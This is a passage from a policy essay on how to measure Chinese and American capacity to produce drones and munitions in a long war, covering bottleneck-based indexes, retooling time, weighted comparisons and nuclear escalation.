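None of the standard measures suits an automated force well. CINC includes steel and soldiers but leaves out electronics, explosives and robots. Manufacturing value added includes goods with little military use, such as furniture and frozen food. RAND's *Assessing Systemic Strengths and Vulnerabilities of China's Defense Industrial Base* estimates that China has about 25 percent of world manufacturing output and that about half of China's manufacturing has both civilian and military uses. That half would be about 12 percent of world output, slightly more than the share UNIDO projects for all American manufacturing in 2030.

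A better measure would start with what drones and robots need:

| Item | Who leads now |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots and small drones | China, by a wide margin |
| Explosives and propellants | Probably China, but with little public data |
| Electricity | China generates more than twice as much as the United States |
| Advanced chips and computing power | The United States and its allies |
| Key minerals | China |

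The RAND report covers 37 minerals that weapons makers need. China dominates the supply of 18 of them, and 14 more come mainly from countries with close ties to China, such as Russia and Brazil. The United States, Australia and Canada lead the supply of only five.

Averaging such a list would repeat one of CINC's faults. Suppose country A has 60 percent of the world's capacity for motors, batteries and airframes but only 5 percent for explosives, while country B has 30 percent of each. Country A's average is 46 percent, compared with 30 for country B. But if every drone needs all four items and trade has stopped, country B could finish six times as many armed drones. The slowest stage limits output, as it did for American shells, so the measure should use the lowest share rather than the average.

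It should also include time, because a civilian factory makes no weapons while it is retooling:

weapons available after T months = stockpile + current output × T + converted output × (T − months to retool)

Civilian plants add nothing to a state's supply of weapons until they have been retooled. Suppose one state has 100,000 drones, makes 20,000 a month, and has civilian plants that could add 200,000 a month after eight months of retooling. Its rival has a million drones, makes 50,000 a month and has no plants to convert. After three months, the first state has had a total of 160,000 drones available and its rival 1.15 million. The first state's total overtakes its rival's only after almost 15 months, or after ten if retooling takes four. By comparison, *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base* cites a projection that American forces would use up their precision munitions within eight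 days in a war over Taiwan.

How fast factories could retool is the hardest item to estimate. The National Defense Industrial Association, the main American industry group, admits that nobody knows how many firms make up the country's defence industry. China is building a national system, the Industrial Internet, to track goods through its supply chains in real time. If it works, Chinese planners would know much sooner which factories could switch to weapons, an advantage that output indexes would not capture.

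### How the ranking shifts as manufacturing gets more weight

The effect of counting factories more heavily can be shown by blending Beckley's measure, the least favourable to China, with manufacturing value added. If w is the weight on manufacturing, from 0 to 1, then:

combined ratio = (ratio on Beckley's measure)^(1 − w) × (ratio on manufacturing)^w

The table uses 0.44 for Beckley's measure throughout.

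| Weight on manufacturing | Present manufacturing ratio (1.7) | UN projection for 2030 (4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 4.1 |

On present figures, China overtakes the United States once manufacturing has a weight of about 60 percent. On the 2030 projection, it does so at 37 percent. If the starting measure is GDP at purchasing power parity instead, China is ahead at every weight.

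How much weight to give each measure thus depends on how long one expects the next war to last and which weapons one expects it to use up. Disagreement over the weights can itself be dangerous. Two governments that each trust the measure that makes them look stronger could both expect to win, and Beckley argues that such false optimism is the one cause most wars share.

### Design, skill and distance

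Output figures also don't account for differences in weapon quality, so they would not have shown Russia's advantage in fibre-optic drones at Kursk. Measures of innovation capture some of these differences. ITIF (2023), a Washington technology-policy think tank, estimated that China's innovation and advanced-industry output was 78 percent of American output in 2010 and had since surpassed it, though China still lagged in proportion to its size. This weakens the assumption that a lower GDP per head means worse weapons. It is less informative about whether Chinese troops, who have no recent experience of war, would use their weapons well.

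Geography matters most for the cheapest weapons. Small American drones, like small crewless boats, would have trouble reaching Taiwan, while China could launch longer-range drones from its own coast. A state with half its rival's output might field more drones at the front if its factories were nearby.

### Whether nuclear weapons would stop the war first

A state that is losing a war of production can threaten to use nuclear weapons instead of accepting defeat. A few hundred warheads that survive an attack could destroy any rival's largest cities, so the state does not need many factories to make the threat. China has several hundred warheads and the United States several thousand, so even a fourfold lead in manufacturing would not protect either country from the other. On this view, great powers would either stop fighting or escalate before new production could decide the war.

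The argument depends on whether the enemy believes the nuclear threat. A government would probably risk nuclear war to prevent its own conquest, but it is much less clear that Washington would do so over Taiwan. Smith expects a dominant China to be able to take disputed territory because nobody else could win a long conventional war. One of his examples is Arunachal Pradesh, a border state of India. India has nuclear weapons, so he must assume that it would not use them to keep one state. If he is right, production could still decide wars over stakes too small to justify a nuclear exchange.

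The war in Ukraine supports that possibility. Russia has suffered enormous losses and repeated attacks on its arms plants without using nuclear weapons, and the two sides have spent years competing in drones and shells. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and has never threatened the survival of the Russian state. Fear of escalation also helped keep NATO's own forces out of the war. Nuclear weapons may therefore have made production matter more there by prolonging a war that direct intervention might have ended sooner.

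The more production mattered, the more dangerous a war between China and the United States would be, because each side would have more reason to bomb factories on the other's home territory. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and the leaders of the one under attack would have minutes to judge whether missiles flying towards a shipyard carried conventional warheads.
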